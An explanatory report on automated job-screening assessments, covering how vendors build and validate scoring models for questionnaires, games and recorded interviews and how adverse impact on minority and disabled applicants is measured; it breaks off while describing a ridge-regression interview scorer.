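# Automated Assessments in Job Screening and Why Fairness Concerns Concentrate There

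## What are the stages of hiring, and where do automated assessments come in?

Automated job assessments are tests, questionnaires, games and recorded or AI-led interviews that software scores. Employers use the scores to decide which applicants to consider further. Many employers buy assessments from specialist vendors and use them early in hiring, when applications far outnumber the people available to read them.

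Employment testing is much older than the software now used for it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) recounts that psychologists brought tests of mental ability to industry in the early 1900s, the US government tested soldiers in both World Wars, and private employers widely adopted testing afterwards. Cognitive tests have put minority applicants at a disadvantage since they came into general use, so complaints of unfairness are just as old. Machine-learning models, which find patterns in existing data, now often score the tests, and since the arrival of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), software can also conduct the interview.

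### One vacancy, four stages

Hiring is a series of decisions, which most writers on the subject divide into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), an early report from Upturn, a US research and advocacy group concerned with technology and civil rights, sorts predictive hiring tools by stage. To find the tools, Rieke and Bogen went to industry conferences and read vendors' marketing and product documents. Many of those products have since changed, but the report is still a useful guide to what each kind of tool does.

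*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment inside a real hiring process, which shows how the stages fit together. The job was junior frontend engineer, a programmer who builds the part of a website that users see. The recruitment platform was micro1, where two of the authors work.

In the first stage, sourcing, the employer gathers applicants by writing a job description, setting an advertising budget and choosing whom to reach. Advertising platforms and job boards also help determine who sees the post, and jobseekers decide whether to apply. Rieke and Bogen found software that predicted how an advertisement's wording would affect the number and gender balance of applicants. They also found job boards that prompted people to apply because they resembled applicants an employer had already liked. The frontend post drew 34,493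 applicants, but nobody has a count of the people who would have applied had they seen it.

In screening, the employer uses résumés, application forms and any assessment results to choose whom to consider further. Aka and colleagues split the applicants at random. They sent 8,957 straight to recruiters, who had each résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. They invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task. Only 6,403 completed it. Of these, 287 met the platform's threshold, which required at least a middling grade in each of three programming skills and in soft skills, two years' experience, and a sufficient score on an automated check for cheating. The threshold was advisory, so recruiters could pick anyone, including people who had skipped the interview. They concentrated on applicants who had passed, and they shortlisted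 35, the number of interview slots available.

Those 35 went on to interviews with a hiring manager who had expertise in the work and had not seen the AI's report. Nineteen passed, with no-shows counted as failures.

Selection covers the final choice, background checks and the terms of the offer. Rieke and Bogen described one tool for this stage that searched applicants' social media for signs of "toxic" behaviour and another that predicted whether a candidate would accept a given salary. The experiment stopped at the hiring manager's decision, but as an illustration, if the employer had one post to fill, selection would have turned away 18 people and the interview 16, compared with the 25,501 removed at screening.

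In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 positions whose applicants played games built by the vendor pymetrics. On average, a position received 2,404 applications, and pymetrics recommended 58.2% of its applicants. For a position matching both averages, the employer would choose whom to interview from the roughly 1,400 people recommended, and the other thousand would probably go no further. The researchers could not observe what employers did with the recommendations, but they reason that no recruiter can read 2,400 applications by hand, so "do not recommend" amounts to rejection in most cases. Rieke and Bogen had earlier made the same point about hiring tools in general, writing that the tools seldom decide whom to hire but "they often automate rejections".

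### What counts as an assessment

An assessment has the applicant do something new and scores the result. Questionnaires include personality tests and situational judgement tests, in which applicants say how they would respond to a problem at work. Games record behaviour instead of answers. In one pymetrics game, red and green dots flash on the screen and the player must click only on the red ones. The vendor uses it to gauge impulsiveness, attention and learning from mistakes, though it looks like a test of reaction time. Assessments also include video and voice interviews, in which applicants either record answers to set questions or talk to an AI that asks follow-up questions.

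Several other tools sort jobseekers but are not assessments in this sense. Job boards that recommend vacancies use profiles and clicks, mostly before anyone has applied. Keyword filters and "knockout questions" apply fixed rules, such as requiring a driving licence. Résumé rankers are harder to distinguish from assessments because they can also use machine learning and produce a score, but they score only what the applicant has already sent in. One product that Rieke and Bogen examined graded each résumé from A to D based on the employer's past decisions.

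An assessment can show things that a résumé doesn't. About 21% of those who completed the frontend interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI gave them the lowest grade, "Not Familiar". But an assessment also takes applicants' time, and three-quarters of those invited never finished. A résumé ranker requires no extra work from applicants, so none drop out at that step.

Writers differ slightly on what counts as an automated assessment. Raghavan and colleagues were interested in prediction, so their survey of 18 vendors left out job boards, rule-based filters, tools that scrape information about candidates from elsewhere, and coding tests that only mark answers right or wrong. A wider definition includes such coding tests, since employers use the scores in the same way. Much commercial software blurs these distinctions by giving everything a single score. In *From Matching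 Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) object to the all-purpose "AI match score" because it takes different evidence to judge whether a person meets a job's requirements and whether they are likely to reply to a recruiter.

### When the interview is the screen

It is no longer clear from the word "interview" which stage of hiring an applicant has reached. In an asynchronous interview, the applicant records answers on an online platform with no interviewer present. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers now widely use AI to assess those answers. In 2018, the vendor HireVue was already selling software that scored each recording from 0 to 100 and let employers automatically reject everyone below a chosen cut-off. Rieke and Bogen classified the product as an interviewing tool, while Raghavan and colleagues counted automatically analysed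 video interviews as screening.

The second classification is more useful for questions of fairness because it follows what happens to the applicant. If a score can end an application before any person has considered it, the employer is screening, even if the invitation calls the exercise something else. An AI can also conduct an interview without screening anyone in this sense. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports a field experiment in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of some 70,000 applicants. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions.

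### Comparing how groups fare

To find out whether a step in hiring favours one group, analysts begin with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass the step. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take an assessment, and that 60 from A and 42 from B pass. The selection rates are 60% and 42%. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by the rate of the most successful group:

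impact ratio for group B = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a measured shortfall in one group's selection rate, whatever its cause. Group B had 42 passes and needed 48 to reach 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, issued the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

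Small samples can produce low ratios by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two pass rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and require a result of at least 1.96. The example gives 2.55, so its gap is significant. With 50 people in each group and the same rates (30 and 21 passes), the ratio is still 0.70, but the result is only 1.80, which is too small to rule out chance.

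The ratio can also understate a disparity. If 95 of 100 pass in one group and 80 of 100 in the other, the ratio is 0.84, too high to be flagged, although the second group's members are four times as likely to fail. When very few people pass, the ratio can instead make a small difference look large. About 1% of those invited to the frontend interview met the threshold, so in a group of 100, one or two people would determine the ratio. The result also depends on whom the analyst counts as an applicant. Women were slightly more likely than men to abandon that interview, and a comparison of only those who finished would miss the difference.

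Adverse impact is a measurement, while disparate treatment and disparate impact are legal terms. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, for example by setting a higher cut-off for women. Disparate impact is the claim that a neutral practice, applied the same way to everyone, causes adverse impact without sufficient justification. A ratio of 0.70 can be grounds for such a claim but is not enough to settle it, because the employer may respond that the assessment is job-related and necessary to the business.

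That answer depends on validity, the degree to which an assessment measures or predicts what the job requires. Raghavan and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that the EEOC accepts. Criterion validity is statistical evidence that people with higher scores later do better on some outcome that matters, such as sales. Content validity means that the test resembles the work, as when a programmer writes code in the test. For construct validity, the employer must show that the assessment measures an underlying trait, such as leadership, and that people need that trait to do the job well.

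A valid test, one that predicts job performance well, may still have adverse impact because it passes one group far less often than another. A lottery would avoid most adverse impact by passing every group at about the same rate, but it wouldn't predict performance at all.

### How many employers use them

The most quoted figure is that over 90% of employers screen applicants with algorithms, but its source measured something narrower. Bommasani and colleagues open their paper by stating the figure as a fact about US employers, and Aka and colleagues write that more than 90% of employers have adopted some form of AI-assisted hiring. Both cite the same source, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture.

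*Hidden Workers*, by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, drew on a survey in January and February 2020 of 2,275 senior leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, all at organisations with at least 50 staff. It found that 63% of the employers, and 75% of those in the United States, used a recruitment management system, which is software that helps to advertise posts and handle candidates. The report's often-quoted figures of 94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill jobs are the shares of employers who used "their" system to filter or rank candidates at the start. An employer without a system cannot filter with it, so these must be shares of the 63%. Roughly 60% of all the employers surveyed therefore filtered or ranked candidates this way, or about 70% in the United States if American users did so at the same rate as the rest.

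The question also covered filtering without AI. Fuller and colleagues asked about twelve criteria. One was assessment results, and others included criminal records, years of experience and gaps in employment, which employers can filter on with a simple rule. The survey supports the claim that automatic filtering was common among medium-sized and large employers in early 2020, but it does not estimate how many used AI or scored assessments.

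More recent figures for AI are lower. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from the US-based Society for Human Resource Management, draws on a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals. Of these, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in human resources, and 27% worked in organisations that used it for recruiting. AI use in human resources was more common in the largest organisations (60%) than in small ones (33%). Because large organisations also receive more applications, the share of applicants who encounter AI tools is probably higher than the share of employers who use them.

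Polls for résumé-writing websites give much higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% of the 1,000 hiring managers polled by Resume Genius said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) puts the share using AI in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human-resources employees. Much of the gap comes from the breadth of the questions, since "somewhere in hiring" includes scheduling a meeting. When Resume Genius asked about particular uses, 35% named screening or ranking applications, which is not far from SHRM's 27% for recruiting.

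None of these surveys counts assessments separately. SHRM's recruiting figure includes résumé parsing and interview scheduling, so the share of employers using AI-scored assessments is probably well below 27%. However, some respondents may not think of a bought-in personality test as AI. Vendors' records give a better idea of how many people take assessments. Between December 2018 and December 2022, pymetrics alone scored about 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers.

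## How is an automated assessment built?

In the fullest version of the process, a vendor builds a new model for each employer. They decide what counts as success in the job, find people whose success they can measure, and have those people take the assessment. Software then searches the results for patterns that distinguish the successful people and scores later applicants by how closely they match those patterns. The process also involves choosing a cut-off score, and it should include a check that high scorers do better work. Even if the developer leaves race and sex out of the model's inputs, the scores can still put one group at a disadvantage.

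### Choosing what to predict

An employer wants good employees, but software can only predict an outcome the employer has recorded, such as sales, length of stay or a manager's annual rating. This outcome is called the target variable. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors who built models from a client's data generally let the client choose the target variable. The choice is often narrow because many companies don't keep thorough records of employee performance.

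Any of these outcomes can mislead. Sales depend partly on which customers and shifts a manager assigns, and length of stay depends on how the employer treats people. If women leave a warehouse sooner because its shifts clash with childcare, a model that predicts length of stay may score applicants lower for anything in the assessment that is more common among women, even if the women who left did good work.

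Managers' ratings are easy to obtain, but they can be biased against minority employees. Suppose an employer has 50 employees from group A and 50 from group B, and 25 in each group do the job well. Managers recognise all 25 good employees in group A but only 15 of the 25 in group B. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would pass 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.6, although the groups perform equally well. Any check against the ratings would find the model perfectly accurate. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes such a model as showing "validity in predicting a biased outcome".

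Raghavan and colleagues concede that vendors have no obviously better option. Nobody has an objective measure of a good employee, and human recruiters also rely on subjective evaluations and their own sense of who fits in. Some vendors explicitly targeted fit. Good&Co, for example, sold tools that matched applicants to a particular team and advertised them as a way to "replicate your top performers". A model for one team is built from data on so few people that an auditor could hardly tell whether it discriminates.

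### Finding people with known outcomes

An employer can record job performance only for the people it hired, so it doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. This gap in the data is largest for the groups it has hired least.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, half from group A and half from group B, and the employer hires 40 of them. A year later, 30 of the 40 are doing well.

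| | Applied | Hired | Doing well | Rejected, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 36 | 28 | 14 |
| Group B | 50 | 4 | 2 | 46 |

Among the people hired, the success rate is 78% for group A and 50% for group B. Group B's rate is based on four people, so one more success would have raised it to 75%. Had the employer hired everybody, between 28 and 42 people in group A and between 2 and 48 in group B would have done well, so the records cannot show which group would have done better.

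A developer who trains a model on these records has 40 examples, only four of them from group B. Even if the model isn't given anyone's group, it may give low scores to characteristics common in group B because two people did badly. It may also miss something that predicts success mainly in group B, since four people are too few to reveal it. The Brookings paper gives the extreme case of an employer that has never hired anyone from a historically Black college, so its data contain no examples from which a model could learn how those graduates perform.

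Past records seldom include game results or recorded answers, so the vendor usually has to ask current employees to take the assessment. This narrows the data again, because it excludes people who left or lost their jobs, and some current employees will refuse or be too busy. The volunteers may also behave differently from applicants, since they already have the job and have less reason to try hard or present themselves well.

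### Training a model: the case of pymetrics

Pymetrics, which sold game-based assessments, trained models without data on unsuccessful employees by comparing staff chosen by the employer with people from its own database, most of whom had presumably never worked for that employer. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest description of this method and reports an audit of the company's source code from the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, but the outside auditors kept control of the methods and findings.

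A job analyst from pymetrics first asked the employer about the role and how it measured performance. Employees in the role then played the games, and the employer provided its performance records. Pymetrics used these to assemble an "in group" of high performers, typically 50 to 100 people. Bommasani and colleagues say that at least 50 current employees were required, and that the employer influenced the model mainly by choosing these employees.

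The in group supplied the positive examples. For the negative examples, pymetrics drew random profiles from its database, which held more than two million players by the time of the audit, and tried to make the sample resemble the people who might apply. The company knew nothing about how the people in this sample would perform in the job, and some would probably have been excellent at it.

Before training, pymetrics removed players who had missed more than two games, filled remaining gaps with the median value and put all the measurements on a common scale. In the code that the auditors examined, each player had 64 measurements, called features. The training method, a support vector machine, represents each player as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and searches for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Before release, pymetrics also used a separate set of players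 to test its models for adverse impact, and looked for combinations of features that would pass.

An applicant then played the games and received a score from 0 to 1. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend". The researchers describe the scores as percentiles, which rank a person against a comparison group, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of doing the job well. The comparison group cannot have been the applicants for the same position, because then half of them would have passed each time, and on average 58.2% did. A score of 0.5 probably marked the middle of a wider group.

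Because the training separated selected employees from other players, the score measured resemblance to those employees. Resemblance and performance can come apart, as an invented example with two features shows:

| Share of people who show it | Strong employees | Weak employees | Database players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful play | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Fast learning from mistakes | 60% | 30% | 60% |

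The training data does not include the weak employees. Careful play is twice as common among strong employees as in the database, so the model would give it weight, even though it doesn't distinguish strong employees from weak ones. Fast learning does distinguish them, but the model would give it no weight on its own because it is just as common in the database as among the strong employees.

Resemblance to current employees may still be useful, since they may play carefully because the job demands care and careless people don't last. But they may play that way because past recruiters liked careful people, or because years in the job have changed their habits. If most of the chosen employees are young men from similar backgrounds, the model may also give higher scores for ways of playing that are common among young men, whether or not the work requires them.

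Neither study established whether people with higher scores did their jobs better. Wilson and colleagues did not audit whether the games measured human capabilities or whether those capabilities mattered for performance, saying that as computer scientists they were not equipped to judge. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of the models' validity or of the applicants' quality. Pymetrics' process included a later study of how hired applicants performed, but the audit did not assess it.

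### Setting a cut-off

A model produces scores, but the employer usually needs a decision. The cut-off can change how groups compare even when the scores stay the same. Suppose that scores in two groups follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is half a standard deviation lower (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). As the cut-off rises, the impact ratio falls:

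| Cut-off | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| Middle | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| High | 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

The same assessment satisfies the four-fifths rule at the low cut-off and fails it badly at the high one. A vendor's assurance about adverse impact therefore applies only to the cut-offs it tested. Pymetrics typically sorted applicants into three tiers, with boundaries at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and tested its final models at both. But employers could ask for other boundaries, and some had applicants sorted into five tiers. A recruiter who interviews only the top tier is in effect using a higher cut-off than one who considers every recommended applicant.

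### Checking whether it works

Developers commonly hold back some of their data during training, then test how well the finished model predicts it. This guards against a model that has just memorised its examples, a serious risk with 64 features and perhaps 50 employees. But the held-back data have the same flaws as the rest. If the target variable is a biased rating, the test measures how well the model reproduces biased ratings. If the model is trained to tell employees from other players, a good result shows only that it can do so.

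Even this basic precaution is not universal. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited consenting providers of AI recruitment tools. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that many providers monitored accuracy and bias, but some tools lacked accuracy testing. *AI in recruitment*, a summary of the audits by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that one provider may have used the same data for training and testing, so that problems with accuracy and bias went undetected. It adds that providers had no standard way of measuring accuracy. One required only that its tool be "at least better than random", a standard the ICO considers too low where the AI makes decisions without human involvement.

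A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failure on a small group. A model that is right about everyone in a group making up 95% of applicants and wrong about everyone else is 95% accurate overall. The Brookings paper uses this example to argue for checking each group separately. A test has differential validity when it predicts performance better for one group than for another, which can happen even if both groups pass at the same rate. In the group it predicts poorly, the test passes more people who will struggle and rejects more who would have done well.

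The best evidence would come from following applicants into the job, but again, the employer can't see how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose that it hired the 40 of the 100 applicants from before who scored above an assessment's cut-off, and that 30 of them (75%) did well. If only 15 of the 60 rejected applicants (25%) would have done well, the assessment was very useful. But if 45 of them (75%) would have, a lottery would have worked equally well, and the employer's records would look the same.

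Missing outcomes can also make a good assessment look weak. Employers often measure validity by the correlation between scores and later performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose the correlation would be 0.5 across all applicants, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. If the employer hires only the top 40% of scorers, the correlation among its hires will be about 0.31, because the low scorers who would have provided the clearest contrast are missing. Psychologists call this restriction of range and have formulas to correct for it, but the formulas depend on assumptions about the applicants who weren't hired.

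An employer could get the missing information by giving every applicant the assessment and ignoring the scores for a while, or by hiring a random sample of low scorers. Both are expensive if the assessment works, because the employer knowingly hires people who are likely to do worse. Testing current employees is quicker and cheaper, but they have all passed an earlier selection.

An assessment that predicts well for one job or applicant pool may predict poorly for another, so an employer cannot simply rely on validation done elsewhere. For example, an assessment that works for city applicants may predict poorly in a rural area, and one that works for sales graduates may fail for warehouse staff.

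### What vendors offered in 2019

Most of what outsiders know about how common these methods are comes from the survey by Raghavan and colleagues, who examined vendors' websites in April 2019. They started with the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a business database, and added 22 companies from two industry reports, including the one by Rieke and Bogen. Of these 322 companies, 39 had no website in English and most of the others did not offer screening assessments, which left 45. The researchers dropped 22 more that did not clearly offer a predictive assessment and five that gave too little information to classify, leaving 18.

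Eleven of the 18 vendors offered question-based assessments, six offered analysis of video interviews and six offered games; some offered more than one type. Eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. Fourteen had 50 or fewer staff. The survey's method favoured start-ups, so the results provide little information about long-established test publishers.

The websites had little information about whether the products worked. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, but only five discussed validation, and two of those only claimed to have done it. Pymetrics offered a small case study, and Koru gave some description of its process. Good&Co published several fairly rigorous studies of its personality measures, but no similar evidence for the algorithm that recommended people based on "culture fit". The researchers followed every link, downloaded reports and watched webinars,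 but they did not ask for sales demonstrations, so they may have missed evidence that some vendors showed clients but did not publish.

### Building for one employer or for many

The survey distinguishes three ways of building an assessment. A custom assessment uses the employer's own data. A semi-custom one is adapted to the employer without using that data. Usually, experts decide which of the vendor's existing measures matter for the job. A pre-built one is the same for every client, or for every client hiring for a certain kind of role.

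| | Vendors offering it in 2019 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 8 | Can fit the particular job and employer | Few employees to learn from, all chosen by that employer |
| Semi-custom | 8 | Can combine a large data set with knowledge of the job | Depends on expert judgement about what the job needs |
| Pre-built | 3 | Can use data from many employers | May suit a particular job or applicant pool poorly |

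Some vendors offered more than one kind, and three did not make their approach clear.

The choice depends partly on sample size. If half of 50 employees show some feature, the typical chance error in that figure is about seven percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for 5,000 employees. Pooling employers' data reduces this error but introduces another if the jobs differ. A pattern that holds across thousands of sales staff may be wrong for an employer whose sales job consists mainly of keeping existing customers happy. Small employers often have no real choice, because they have too few staff to train a custom model. For large employers, a bigger data set is not necessarily fairer, since thousands of past hires can reflect the same preferences as fifty.

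Semi-custom assessments are meant to provide both benefits. Koru and Plum.io measured a fixed set of competencies, such as "grit", and experts decided which ones each job required. The vendor 8 and Above profiled applicants on more than 60 traits from a 30-second video and combined them into one score for the client. But a trait is harder to check than a sales figure. To train a model to measure openness from a video, a developer needs some other measure of openness, usually an existing personality test, and the results of different tests for the same trait do not match perfectly.

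HireVue's interview assessments avoid this problem by using human judgements of the answers. Its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes separate models for 19 competencies, each developed from expert ratings of past answers to similar questions. For customers who choose its modular system, the company's psychologists analyse the job and help decide which competencies to assess. HireVue (2022) reported training data of more than 125,000 ratings of more than 30,000 answers, or about four ratings per answer.

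This approach changes the missing-data problem, because raters can judge any recorded answer, so rejected candidates can contribute to the training data. However, the target variable is now a rater's opinion of an answer, which a model can predict very well without predicting performance at work. Using several raters can cancel out their individual quirks, but not a prejudice they share. The employer also depends on the job analysis being right, because an accurate score for adaptability is of little use if the job requires little of it.

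### What vendors disclose now

HireVue now explains much more than it did in 2019, when the survey found nothing on its website about validation. It publishes the source of its training ratings, the steps in its scoring and the statistical tests it uses to check for differences between groups. On its help pages, HireVue acknowledges that more of the training interviews came from the United States than from other regions, but says its research found comparable accuracy across regions. These are the company's own accounts, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons helped prepare the 2025 statement. They help explain the method, but an outsider would need the underlying data to check the results.

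One well-documented vendor is also a poor guide to the rest. The ICO's auditors saw internal documents and interviewed technical staff, which the 2019 researchers could not do. The auditors made 296 data protection recommendations to the providers they audited, which accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Simmons & Simmons reports that almost all the providers had trained and tested their tools on candidate information already collected from recruiters, usually with identifying details removed or replaced. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, reports that some had not ensured their training data were diverse and representative. The better providers published detailed explanations of their AI, and some gave each recruiter a separate model to tailor.

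Outside researchers still complain of secrecy. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites earlier work that found gaps between vendors' claims about discrimination and their evidence, and continuing problems with proprietary information.

Vendors sometimes lack the demographic data they need to check for bias. In its *AI Readiness Guide*, HireVue says that its monitoring after release may include adverse impact analyses where the employer supplies this data. Pymetrics likewise needed the employer's permission to collect it, and about 60% of the applicants in the records that Bommasani and colleagues studied had no race recorded. Some UK providers tried to make up for missing data by guessing gender or ethnicity from an application, or from a name alone. The ICO found these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and providers often made them without a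 lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge.

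## How do questionnaires, games and recorded interviews become scores?

A questionnaire produces choices between statements, a game produces a log of clicks and their timing, and a recorded interview produces speech that software turns into text. Developers reduce this material to numbers, called features, and combine them into a score. Each format can lower people's scores for something the job doesn't require.

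### Questionnaires

In the simplest personality tests, applicants rate statements such as "I finish what I start" from 1 to 5, and the software averages the ratings for each trait. Most people can guess which answers look good, so some publishers have applicants choose between two statements that sound about equally flattering.

ADEPT-15, a personality test sold by the consultancy Aon, asks applicants to choose between paired statements. The American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil-rights organisation, describes the test in detail in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which it filed to ask the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon. Applicants pick the statement in each pair that they agree with more and indicate how strongly they agree. They can't skip a pair or agree with both statements. As the test goes on, the software estimates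 the applicant's level on 15 traits and uses the earlier answers to choose the next pair from a stock of more than 1,000 statements, so two applicants may answer largely different questions.

A single choice shows only which of two statements fits the applicant better. Someone who is both sociable and calm may answer a pair about those traits the same way as someone who is neither, so the software needs many pairs to tell them apart. The employer can receive a score for each trait or a single score for overall fit with the position. Employers can also limit the test to the traits they consider relevant.

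Some of these traits overlap with signs of disability. The ACLU represents an autistic applicant who recalled a statement like "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". A questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for autism includes almost the same item. The ACLU also cites a 2019 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that linked autism to higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four traits in the standard five-factor model of personality. Ten of Aon's 15 traits come from that model.

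This makes low scores on several traits likely, but it doesn't show how autistic applicants fare on ADEPT-15. Aon has described a case study in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. Its disability group combined all disabilities and included only people willing to report one, so the study doesn't show how autistic applicants fare either. Whether a low score is unfair also depends on the job, because trouble reading faces may matter a great deal in counselling but very little in bookkeeping.

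Psychologists have long disagreed about whether personality tests belong in hiring. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1965 literature review that found little evidence that the tests predicted performance, and several later reviews that reached the same conclusion. Employers kept using the tests anyway. Psychologists came to view the tests more favourably in the 1990s with the rise of the five-factor model, though the controversy continued.

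In a situational judgement test, applicants choose how they would act in a given situation rather than describe their character. For example, a customer might demand a refund that company policy forbids, and the applicant must choose whether to refuse, call a manager, pay the refund or offer an exchange. The test's developer can ask experienced staff to rate the four responses and give more points for the ones they prefer. Or the developer can give points for the responses that strong employees choose more often than weak employees do.

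These tests can claim content validity because their questions can resemble the work. But the points also reflect the habits of the people who set them. If the experienced staff who set the points all come from a company where people solve problems alone, an applicant who learned elsewhere to involve a manager early will lose points, even though a day's training could change that habit.

### Personality scores without a questionnaire

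Some products estimate personality from a résumé or social media profile, without asking the applicant anything. They produce the same kind of score as an assessment, though they aren't assessments in the sense used here. The stability of their scores is unusually easy to test because a researcher can submit the same person's documents repeatedly.

Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. They submitted volunteers' résumés and profiles in pairs that differed in one respect, such as file format, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. They adopted a textbook standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals, under which a correlation of 0.90 is the minimum and 0.95 is desirable.

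The practical meaning of these correlations is clearer if an employer rejects the lower-scoring half of applicants. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of people who would get a different result the second time is as follows:

| Correlation between two scorings | Applicants whose result would change |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.72 | 24% |
| 0.23 | 43% |
| 0 (no relationship) | 50% |

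Crystal fell below the minimum when the researchers changed only the file format. The correlation between scores from PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumés was about 0.82 for two of its four traits. Two people's "Steadiness" scores rose from about 30 to about 60 when they used a PDF instead of plain text, while two others' scores roughly halved.

Switching from a résumé to a LinkedIn profile made a much bigger difference. When Crystal scored both on the same day, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The two documents contain different text, but both vendors treated them as interchangeable sources of information about the same personality, so an employer could have compared one applicant's résumé with another's profile.

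Humantic AI's personality scores were consistent across file formats, with correlations of at least 0.98. But once it had processed a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn link, it returned the same scores for any later document with that address, even if the page was otherwise blank. In one case it attached a volunteer's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the volunteer had listed as a reference.

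The audit did not test whether either product predicted job performance, and didn't need to, because scores that change with the file format can't be a valid measure of a person. Consistent scores would not be enough to show validity, since a test can give the same wrong answer every time. Both products may have changed since 2021.

### Games

Games record both how people play and how well they do. In the pymetrics game with red and green dots, for example, software can calculate a player's average reaction time, the number of clicks on the wrong colour and how much the player slows down after a mistake. In a standard laboratory task, the player earns money for each pump of a balloon but loses it if the balloon bursts. The measure of risk-taking is the average number of pumps, usually counted only for balloons that did not burst.

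According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics built 16 games to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability, and applicants played 12 or all 16. Because the company compared applicants with an employer's own staff, cautious play could raise a person's score for one position and lower it for another. Pymetrics reused the results if the applicant applied for another position within 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a migraine could have those results used in several applications.

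Aon's gridChallenge, by contrast, has right answers. Players see circles or arrows light up briefly and must remember their positions and order while answering distracting questions, such as whether a pattern is symmetrical. Their score, from 0 to 100, is meant to reflect working memory. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) quotes Aon's advice to use the game early, before employers spend time on résumés and interviews.

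The same document reports that, in Aon's study, white test-takers had the highest average score and Black test-takers the lowest. Averages do not show whether the lower scorers would do worse work, or how many people an employer would reject, which depends on the cut-off. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that cognitive tests partly predict job performance but often disadvantage minority candidates who do the job equally well.

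Timing is a particular problem for disabled applicants. Suppose one player takes 400 milliseconds to click on a dot and 460 after making a mistake. Another thinks equally fast but has a hand condition that adds 150 milliseconds to every click, giving 550 and 610. A model that uses average reaction time will rate the second player as slower to process information, while one that uses the slowdown after mistakes will rate the two equally, since it is 60 milliseconds for both. But if each dot disappears after half a second, the second player will miss most of them, and the log will look like an inattentive player's.

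This example shows how a timed game could penalise a disability, but there is little public evidence on how often that happens. The ACLU says that gridChallenge "may" unfairly screen out disabled people and that it is unknown whether Aon or employers have checked. Evidence that games predict performance is also limited. *The potential of game- and video-based assessments for social attributes* (Leutner, Sonia-Cristina and colleagues, 2021), which had two authors from HireVue, noted that employers were adopting games and video analysis although little research had examined whether they were suitable for measuring non-cognitive traits.

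### Recorded interviews

Avery and colleagues describe how one of the world's largest automated interview platforms scores a recorded interview. Applicants for programming, web design and content jobs answered five standard questions, including one about a time they felt overwhelmed or stressed. They had one minute to practise each answer and up to two minutes to record it, as either audio or video.

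Software first transcribes the speech. The rest of the process uses only the transcript, so the applicant's face, tone of voice and background do not directly affect the score. The scoring software also does not receive the applicant's résumé, gender or other demographic details.

A language model called RoBERTa then converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning in context. Developers first trained the model to predict hidden words in a large number of documents, which taught it general patterns of English, and then refined it on interview transcripts. The platform also uses a much simpler method, a "binary bag of words", which records whether each word appears in the answer and ignores grammar and order.

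Finally, a scoring model combines these features. It uses a method called ridge regression, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the results:

predicted rating = baseline + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

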